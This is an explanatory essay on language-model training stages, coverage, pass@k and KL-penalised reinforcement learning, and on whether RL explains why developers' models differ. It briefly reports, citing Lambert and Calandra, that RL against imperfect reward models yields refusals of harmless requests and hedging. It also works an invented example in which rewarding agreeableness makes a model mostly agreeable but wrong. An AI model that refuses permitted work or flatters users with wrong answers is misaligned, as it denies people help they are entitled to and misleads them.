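# Text prediction, reinforcement learning, and why AI developers' models differ

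## How language models are trained, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (word or word piece) that might come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It answers questions, translates and repairs software in the same way. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, then train it further so that its output is useful to people who make requests.

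Each stage needs a signal, a number for how good the network's output was. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections). The signals differ a good deal between stages. Suppose, for example, that a programmer pastes in a short function that averages a list of numbers but crashes when the list is empty, and adds "fix this bug".

Most of the detail below comes from what developers have published about how they made two models, Olmo 3 and Kimi-Dev. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with the data and code for every stage. Kimi-Dev, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a model for repairing software. Commercial developers disclose much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are developed. The order of the training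 stages is well established, but their proportions at a given company mostly are not.

### The stages that predict text

Pre-training means training a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training set of 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from web pages, academic papers, code repositories and other sources. At each position, the algorithm assigns a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. It does not depend on whether the text is correct, so each token of a correct bug fix in a code repository counts as much as each token of a wrong one on a forum.

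Those trillions of tokens include many functions that divide by the length of a list, along with the crash reports and patches that followed. To predict this text well, a model has to learn something about empty lists. Pre-training produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. If the programmer gives it the faulty function and the words "fix this bug", it continues the document. A corrected function is one likely continuation, but so is another user's complaint about the same crash, because web pages often continue that way.

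The next stage, mid-training, still trains the model to predict text, with the same penalty, but on selected data such as worked solutions and code. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives its own working definition, a phase shorter than pre-training and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes training a model to handle longer documents.

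This stage can train a model to fix bugs very directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, took another company's base model, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and trained it on about 150 billion tokens drawn from millions of GitHub issues (public bug reports) and the code changes that resolved them. Roughly half of that was synthetic reasoning and tool use, made up of about 20 billion tokens repeated four times. The model learned to predict, token by token, what a developer changed after reading a report like our programmer's. Yang and colleagues also compared training on 50, 100 and 150 billion tokens of this material, with the same light fine-tuning afterwards, and the model fixed bugs better with each increase.

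Developers often publish a "base model" that has already been through mid-training. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training data for Olmo 3 Base. Such a model has already had some training in responding to requests, so comparing it with the finished version understates the effect of the training that followed plain pre-training.

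### The stages that train for use

Post-training covers all training after pre-training that shapes how the model behaves, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. (Mid-training sits before it, though the border is blurry.)

Instruction tuning is supervised training on example requests paired with good responses, and many papers call it supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The penalty is again −log *p* on the next token, but in the new training text the request "fix this bug" is always followed by a repaired function and never by another complaint. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. Developers now often train a model on responses written by another model, which is called distillation. Kimi-Dev learned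 its step-by-step style of debugging from solutions by DeepSeek R1, and most of the 2.3 million examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 contain text from R1 or from Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

In instruction tuning, the model learns only from answers written by others. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, which are scored, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The two main forms of RL differ in where the score comes from.

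In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model of human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several replies to the same prompt. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and used its output as the score while the language model was trained on about 31,000 further prompts. For our programmer, this favours a repair that a reader likes, one that is clear, on topic and explained. The procedure doesn't require anyone to run the code. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that the model hedged too much partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

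Some developers now use preference pairs without any RL. Ettinger and colleagues took a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer to the same prompt and trained Olmo 3 directly to favour the strong one, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their results suggest that the form of the training signal can matter as much as the text it is based on. In a test on a development version, training the model to imitate the strong answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer those same answers over weak ones raised the score to 72.9.

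Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces a judge's preferences with a program that checks the result, for example by checking a maths answer or running software tests. In Kimi-Dev, a repair earns 1 if it passes every unit test (a small program that checks one behaviour of the code) and 0 otherwise, no matter how well it is explained. If the tests expect the average of an empty list to be zero, a repair that raises an error fails, even if a human reader might find the error sensible. Training this way at scale requires RL environments, each made up of a set of tasks, the tools available for them and a grader. Yang and colleagues built theirs so that over 10,000 isolated copies could run at once.

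The arithmetic of the update is simple and will matter later. For each problem the model makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. In the version that Ettinger and colleagues use, attempt *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* gets the weight

*A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*r*),

and every token of the attempt carries that same weight, wrong turns included. Say the model tries the averaging function ten times and two repairs pass. The mean is 0.2, so the algorithm pushes the two successes up with weight 0.8 and the eight failures down with weight 0.2. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all ten pass.

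RLVR therefore depends on what the model can already do occasionally. The probability a model gives to complete correct answers before reinforcement learning starts is usually called coverage, though some papers call it support. Yang and colleagues initially drop every problem that the model fails in all 16 tries, since it would contribute nothing, and bring some back once the model has improved. But 16 failures don't prove that coverage is zero, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row.

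RLHF on the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computation used to pre-train it. For the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, the text-predicting stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, though the number of chips varied. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements in capabilities have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

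### Counting successes over many attempts

Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, is about 73%. A model that rarely succeeds on one try may therefore usually produce a correct answer if someone samples 64 times and checks the results.

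In practice nobody knows *p*, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success: 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four successes in 200 attempts and *k* = 64, this method gives 79%, while putting the estimated *p* into the formula gives 73%.

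Published figures are averages over many problems, so two models with the same score on one attempt can score very differently when given more. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem would solve about 73% of them given 64 attempts at each, while a model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest would stay at 2%. Codex, the early OpenAI programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard for Codex, it would have solved practically all of them with a hundred attempts.

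A pass@k score also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. A correct answer also counts toward pass@k even though the user might never find it. Kimi-Dev resolved 48.0% of a set of 500 real GitHub issues when it wrote one candidate repair and one test for each, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and used the tests to choose a repair. A perfect choice among the same repairs would have resolved more.

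### The two questions

One question is whether the aim of predicting text differs from the aim of being useful on new tasks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that next-word prediction is "only a proxy" for what developers want. The proxy may fall short in two ways. A base model may be able to repair a buggy function but continue with forum chatter instead, which a few thousand training examples could plausibly fix. Or it may lack the ability to handle a bug unlike those in its training text, in which case training it to respond politely will not help. Improvement on tasks outside the training set is called transfer, and experiments are needed to determine how much of it each training stage produces.

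In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper and co-founder of the AI company SSI, for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second one, then bring back the first when he complained. He takes this as a sign that models generalise much worse than people do. This is an anecdote about 2025 systems, and it doesn't clearly count against text prediction, because Sutskever guesses that RL may make models too narrow, or that developers may choose RL tasks with benchmarks in mind.

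The other question is whether RL is why developers' models differ. Near the end of the same interview, Patel remarked how similar language models are, even from different companies that may have trained on different data. Sutskever doubted that the data differ so much. He said that "all the pre-trained models are pretty much the same" because they learn from the same text, and that RL and post-training are "where some differentiation starts to emerge", since different people come up with different RL training.

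This is an informed opinion, but Sutskever stated it as a belief and offered no measurements, so it needs testing. It also contains more than one claim. Patel was asking about diversity of ideas, like that in a team of scientists. This differs from a capability profile, which is a model's relative strengths across kinds of task, apart from its overall level. Two models could be equally good at maths and equally weak at law yet propose different experiments, or have different strengths yet propose similar ones. Sutskever also said "RL and post-training", which includes instruction tuning and DPO, so a difference that arises after pre-training needn't come from RL.

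There are early reasons to doubt both halves. Ettinger and colleagues ran twelve base models through one set of tests and found that their strengths differed widely. Seed, a 36-billion-parameter model, had the highest score of the twelve on code (54.9) and the lowest on maths (15.3), while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 36.3 on code and 62.0 on maths. Some of this difference is probably an artefact. Seed also scored highest on multiple-choice science questions, which suggests that its low maths score was due more to the format of the tests than to the maths. Several of the models may also have had mid-training on unknown content. Still, these results don't support a claim as strong as "pretty much the same".

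Post-training can also make models more alike. Kimi-Dev combines Alibaba's base model, DeepSeek's worked solutions and Moonshot's own RL. When developers distil from the same few teacher models, some of the resemblance between their own models may come from those teacher models rather than from shared web text.

The two questions are connected through coverage. If RL mostly makes a model do more often what it could already do, the base model sets the limits of its profile, and RL determines which parts of that profile users see. If RL builds new abilities, a developer's choice of environments could make two similar base models very different. Theory can establish what each training objective rewards, but not how large the effects are in a real network. Testing one model before and after post-training measures the change, and pass@k on the base model gives some idea of how much of the resulting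 ability was already there. Neither test shows where an ability came from. To find out, researchers train small models on data they control completely, so that they know which component skills (single operations that a longer solution needs, which some papers call primitives) the model had encountered before RL began.

The most direct tests of Sutskever's claim about developers apply one recipe to several base models, or several recipes to one base model, because only these tests vary one cause at a time. Transfer tests are also relevant, because if RL on maths improved everything equally, a developer's choice of tasks would hardly affect the model's profile. The only evidence about the commercial systems Patel had in mind comes from measurements of released models and developers' own accounts. But those systems differ in data, size, mid-training and post-training all at once, so a gap between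 two of them can't by itself be attributed to RL.

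## What text prediction and reinforcement learning optimise, in theory

Pre-training gives the model a penalty of −log *p* on every token. Researchers call the average of this penalty the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>* | *x*<sub>1</sub> … *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* in a text of *T* tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave it after seeing every token before it. The model that would make this loss as small as possible is the one that pre-training aims at, whether or not training ever gets there.

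### The best possible text predictor

Take a single context, and let *q*(*x*) be the share of the time that token *x* comes next in the training text. The average penalty in that context has two parts:

−Σ *q*(*x*) log *p*(*x*) = −Σ *q*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) + Σ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)].

The first part depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* for every token and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. The probabilities of whole answers then match their frequencies too, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Drawing tokens one at a time from such a model gives exactly the distribution of the original text, as *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan,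 2024) points out, so the model produces bad answers as often as people wrote them.

Suppose that in the training text, a faulty function and the words "fix this bug" come before a correct repair 30% of the time, a wrong repair 20% of the time and further complaints 50% of the time. If we treat each kind of continuation as a single token, a model that matches these shares has an average penalty of 1.03 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives the correct repair a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each would be far more useful to the programmer, but its average penalty is 2.13, so pre-training pushes away from it.

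But the match holds separately for each context. If correct repairs follow the words "accepted answer" 80% of the time, the best predictor writes a correct repair after them 80% of the time. So someone who wants good answers from a base model can look for a context that good answers usually follow, and post-training may partly amount to making that context permanent.

### From prediction to understanding

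Some researchers argue that reproducing the training text well enough takes a great deal of ability. Sutskever made this case years before the 2025 interview, in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, a 2022 episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast. Greenberg asked him how prediction relates to understanding, and Sutskever gave the example of a mystery novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. He argued that a system that predicts the name well must have understood something significant about the plot. He added that understanding is a "nebulous" concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts text.

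Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, put it more strongly in a later interview with Patel, saying that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The online essay *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* applies the same reasoning to a physics professor who answers a question nobody has asked before. A model that predicts the answer the first time it appears can't have memorised it, so it must be able to do at least that much physics.

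I think it's true that if a model's predictions are good enough, it has the ability. But the loss is a weak guide to whether a model has reached that point. Say the novel is 100,000 tokens long, and a better model narrows the culprit from ten equally likely suspects to two. The penalty on the culprit's name falls by about 1.6, which lowers the average penalty over the whole book by 0.000016. A model could predict the book very well on average without having followed the plot.

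The argument also leaves open what the model will do with its understanding. If the text is a forum post by a reader who has guessed wrong, the best prediction is the wrong name, even if the network represents the right one. Patel raised the related worry that a model trained to imitate people can only match them. Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, since a good enough network could probably extrapolate to such a person. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But if no such person wrote any of the training text, the loss doesn't measure whether the extrapolation is right. In 2022 he had described GPT-3's abilities more modestly, as a "reflection and interpolation of things that people do in text".

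### An easy rule that next-token training missed

The argument from prediction to understanding also assumes that training finds a good predictor when one exists. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task where training did not find one. The task uses a graph with a central node and several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links, the number of the central node and the number of a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write the path from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to start at the goal, trace the only route back to the centre and write it in reverse.

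In training, the model predicts each node of the path from the correct nodes before it, a practice called teacher forcing. Only the first step needs planning, because every node after it has just one link leading outwards. The model can therefore learn a shortcut for the later nodes, which is to find the previous node in the list and copy its neighbour without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that once the model has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing more about the route from the later nodes, and the first node alone is too little to learn the backward method from.

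The researchers trained transformers (the standard design for language models) and Mamba, another architecture, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were right about one time in *d*, where *d* is the number of arms, the same as random guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut. Training on reversed paths, which start at the goal, made the task learnable. Hiding the earlier nodes during training also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

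This failure doesn't show that the optimum is bad, because training never reached it. The next-token loss is lower for the right method. With two arms, a model that guesses the first node has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on that token, and a model that uses the right method has a loss of zero.

Later work has considerably narrowed the result. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure with ten times as much data, then changed how the graph was written. When he kept the links of each arm together and put the question before the graph, ordinary next-token training succeeded in all 11 runs, on graphs with two to five arms. With shuffled links it still failed. It also failed when he asked for only the first node, where the shortcut can't operate, so part of the difficulty is piecing the arms together from a scrambled list.

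Other researchers changed the training signal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state, and it solved close to 100% of these graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers to predict one extra token ahead. Accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes rose from 50% to 100%, although the models still wrote one token at a time during testing. The researchers also tried a tree that branches at every node, which removes the shortcut. Models trained only to predict the next token did begin to learn this task, and they improved with more data and larger sizes, but models trained to predict several tokens at once still did better in most settings. The gain varied a lot between tasks, with accuracy rising only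 from 60% to 65% on a number puzzle called Countdown but from 10% to 87% on a kind of logic puzzle.

These small networks were each trained on a single artificial task and had to give the first node without any working. A model that writes out the route backwards before it answers has a much easier problem. Developers have also changed how they train models. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, was trained to predict several tokens at a time. The 2024 result suggests that the easiest way to predict a text may not be the method that solves the problem, but it does not establish a limit on current models.

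### Why equal losses can hide different coverage

Later training depends on a base model's coverage of correct answers, which is only loosely related to its loss. As an invented example, two models are given a set of problems, each with a single correct answer in the training text. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 10%. Model B gives half of them essentially 100% and the other half 1%. Their average losses on whole answers are the same, because −log 0.1 is the average of −log 1 and −log 0.01. With one attempt per problem, A solves 10% and B about 50%, but with 20 attempts, A solves 88% and B 59%.

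The two models would also respond differently to RL. Under the update described earlier, a model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail. Model B nearly always succeeds on its easy half and usually fails every attempt at the rest, so it learns nothing from most problems. Model A gets a mixture of successes and failures on most problems, which makes it the better starting point for RL even though it looks far worse when judged on a single attempt.

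Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop this into a theory. Draw an answer *y* to a prompt *x* from the training distribution *π*<sub>D</sub>, and compare the probability it has there with the probability it has under the model *π*. Their coverage profile is

Cov<sub>*N*</sub> = Pr[ *π*<sub>D</sub>(*y*|*x*) / *π*(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N* ],

the share of answers that the model makes at least *N* times too rare. Despite the name, a low value is good. At *N* = 20, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 50%. The average of the logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence, which is the part of the loss that a model can reduce. The coverage profile instead measures how often the ratio is very large, and two models can have the same average while differing in how many extreme cases they have.

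The profile matters most directly for best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is both necessary and sufficient for this to work, provided the training data contain good answers. They cite evidence that current RL methods can fail without coverage, but say that nobody has worked out the minimal conditions for RL to succeed.

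Chen and colleagues' main theorem shows that the model that best fits the training data has much better coverage than its loss implies, and that in many cases the length of the answer hardly matters. A low loss does guarantee some coverage, but the guarantee weakens as answers get longer, because small errors on each token add up. That guarantee alone would suggest that long solutions need an impractical number of attempts. The theorem holds because each training answer the model makes *N* times too rare adds at least log *N* to its loss, so a model that made many of them much too rare couldn't be the best fit.

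They give a toy case in which the two measures differ greatly. One answer is so rare that it never appears in the training sample. The best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, even though that answer is the only one the model fails to cover.

The theorem applies to the model that fits the data best, but a real training run can go wrong before it reaches that model. In a small experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence kept falling as training continued, while coverage at times got worse. The saved version with the lowest divergence did not do best over many attempts. A developer who chooses a base model by its loss alone could therefore pick a poor starting point for RL. How often this happens at commercial scale is unknown. The theory also makes simplifications, such as assuming that prompts are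 the same in pre-training and post-training, and counting the probability of exact solutions even though many different solutions may lead to the same right answer.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Text prediction has a whole distribution as its target. RL has a score to maximise, and if nothing else constrains it, the best model is any model that always gives a top-scoring answer. Many recipes therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write the objective as

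*J* = average reward − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *π* is the model in training, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the model before RL, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in pre-training. The pre-training loss is severe on a model that neglects something in the text, while this penalty is severe on a model that writes something the starting model would hardly ever write.

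The best model under this objective has a simple form:

*π*\*(*y*|*x*) = *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*/*β*) / *Z*,

where *r* is the reward for answer *y*, and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective. For each prompt, *J* becomes *β* log *Z* − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the second is at its best, zero, when *π* equals *π*\*. So the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(*r*/*β*).

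With *β* = 0.25 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, each correct answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If correct answers start at 5%, their weight becomes 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73 against 0.95 for the rest, which gives them a share of 74%. If they start at one in a million, the same factor raises them to only about 5 in 100,000. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Correct answers all get the same factor, so their proportions relative to each other don't change, and a correct repair with a clear explanation gains nothing over one that nobody can read.

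Suppose two developers start from the same base model. On some set of questions, 5% of its answers are correct, 20% are agreeable but wrong, and 75% are neither. One developer rewards correctness and the other rewards agreeableness, both with *β* = 0.25.

| Kind of answer | Base model | After rewarding correctness | After rewarding agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 74% | 0.4% |
| Agreeable but wrong | 20% | 5% | 93% |
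| Neither | 75% | 20% | 6% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Sutskever could be right that similar base models turn into different products. The result depends on how common each kind of answer was in the base model. Both were already fairly common, and the kind that started out more common ended up further ahead. For the second developer's model, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 24%, although no answer has become impossible.

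### Where practice departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of a perfect search over every possible answer. In actual training, the model learns only from the answers it produces. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly, 160,000 attempts have only about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. Foster and colleagues make the same criticism of popular methods such as PPO (the most common RL algorithm for RLHF) and online versions of DPO. These methods have no mechanism for seeking out novel answers, so they are unlikely to find a rare good one.

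A developer could try to help rare answers by weakening the penalty. At *β* = 0.05, the multiplying factor is about 485 million, and the formula raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. But training still has to find that answer by sampling. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs, for a simplified kind of model where training adjusts only how the model weighs a fixed set of features. The bound is on the order of either exp(*R*<sub>max</sub>/*β*), where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible reward, or the largest ratio between an answer's probability in the best model and its probability in the base model, whichever is smaller. Here the ratio is smaller, at about a million, so training would need at least roughly a million samples.

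This limit is on computation, not on the amount of feedback. Foster and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that deliberately explores and needs relatively few scored answers even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows whether it can run in a reasonable time. Their own method samples from the base model to narrow the search, which takes extra computation, and the amount still grows as coverage gets worse.

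RL can be more powerful than the worked example suggests. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so success on easy problems can change what it does on hard ones. A rare solution may also consist of common steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, the chance of getting all of them right is about one in a million. A learner that could explore and get feedback one step at a time would need only a few tries per step. Foster and colleagues show that, under extra assumptions, exploring in stages requires coverage only at each token, which is much easier to achieve than coverage of whole answers. Testing whether ordinary RL, with a single score at the end, can combine component skills in this way requires experiments that control what the model learned first.

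A developer can also leave out the penalty, which makes *β* zero, and the formula then gives no definite answer. In that case, how far the model drifts from its starting point depends on the size of each update and when training stops, so two developers using the same reward could end up with different models. Even with a penalty, a run may stop long before it reaches the optimum. The 74% and 93% in the table are therefore end points of an idealised process, not forecasts.

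### The reward is also a stand-in

So far *r* has meant whatever the developer wants, but in RLHF it is the output of a reward model. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the resulting problem objective mismatch. The developer trains the reward model and the language model separately, judges the result by other tests or by how users respond, and assumes that success at one step carries over to the next. In particular, engineers commonly take a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving.

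The invented base model shows how this can mislead. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to both correct answers and agreeable wrong ones. With *β* = 0.25, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.95, which looks like a success. But only 19% of the answers are now correct, and 76% are agreeable and wrong. There are still four agreeable wrong answers for every correct one, because optimisation preserves the base model's proportions among answers with the same reward.

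Reward models do make such mistakes. Lambert and Calandra report that reward models typically agree with people's choices on new examples at most 60–75% of the time. Some of the shortfall arises because the people who supply the choices often disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's contractors did. But RL searches for answers with high scores, so it also finds answers that the reward model overrates. Lambert and Calandra attribute several familiar habits of chat models to this, including wordiness, hedging and refusals of harmless requests. Their position paper doesn't, however, measure how much of each habit comes from the reward.

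DPO has no separate reward model, which removes one source of error, but it still depends on the preference pairs being a good guide to what users want. RLVR avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but when the reward comes from software tests, it covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

Lambert and Calandra also see a mismatch in text prediction, where the loss scores single tokens but nearly every evaluation scores the whole output. They consider it less misleading than the mismatch in RL, where people read the training signal itself as a measure of performance.

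## The same model before and after instruction training

The most direct way to see what post-training does is to test the same model before and after it. OpenAI ran the first large comparison of this kind in 2022, between the base model GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues give examples of how predicting web text differed from following instructions. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, as though continuing a list of exercises. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it offered four multiple-choice answers. InstructGPT wrote the story and explained the list, though not quite correctly.

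The researchers chose these prompts to make their point. But they mention that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so it had at least some of the ability but often didn't use it.

### Why people preferred a much smaller model

Ouyang and colleagues applied instruction tuning and then RLHF to GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors then compared the models' outputs on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors who had not produced any training data had similar preferences.

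The small model was still much less capable. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 55.9% against 79.1% for the large GPT-3. On SQuAD, a reading test, it scored 58.3 against 69.8. People presumably preferred it because it did what they asked. This is good evidence that much of the gap between a text predictor and a useful assistant was in behaviour, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers sent, most of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

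A good prompt narrowed the gap without any training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would answer it properly. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without this text, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the better of the researchers' versions.

The choice of instructions mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which rephrase standard language tests as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT had learned from far fewer prompts. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering, but those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers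 wanted.

### What GPT-3 lost, and how OpenAI recovered most of it

InstructGPT's training also lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
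| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy, and it is this version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. During RL, the researchers kept training the model to predict samples of GPT-3's original training text, eight for every RL attempt. The objective became

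average reward − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>SFT</sub>) + *γ* · average log *π*(pre-training text),

where *π*<sub>SFT</sub> is the instruction-tuned model that RL started from and *γ* sets the weight of the text prediction. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The recovery was incomplete, however. On DROP without worked examples, the model scored 15.2 against GPT-3's 27.5.

A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues raised *β* to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model, the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell considerably. This is probably because the penalty only compares the two models on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to limit how the model changes on other kinds of text.

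It isn't clear how much ability the model had lost. SQuAD and DROP score the overlap between the model's answer and a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points without getting worse at reading comprehension. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the RL runs started from a more lightly tuned model than the one in the "instruction tuning only" column.

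### How little training is enough

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, asked how much of this training is necessary. They proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. To test it, they trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples with no RL. They picked 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves.

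Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation, and in ten test chats 15 of LIMA's 42 replies failed to do what the user asked. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training data and trained again from the base model, only 1 of 46 replies failed. They argue that so few examples could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must already have had most of the ability. The sample was small and the researchers graded the replies themselves, but the failure rate fell sharply.

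As this training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen, while ChatGPT rated its replies more highly. Ouyang and colleagues had already seen this with InstructGPT, whose loss on unseen demonstrations started to rise after one pass through the data, even though people preferred models trained for more passes. So the next-token loss was a poor guide to usefulness even when the text to predict consisted of good answers.

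Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt to make base models answer like assistants, without any further training. They put the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every request, describing a helpful and honest assistant and giving three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 with this prompt and 3.33 with a bare template instead. Meta's chat version, trained with instruction tuning and RLHF, averaged 4.67. The 7-billion-parameter base model improved from 2.90 to 4.33 but stayed below its chat version's 4.47, so the method seems to need a strong base model.

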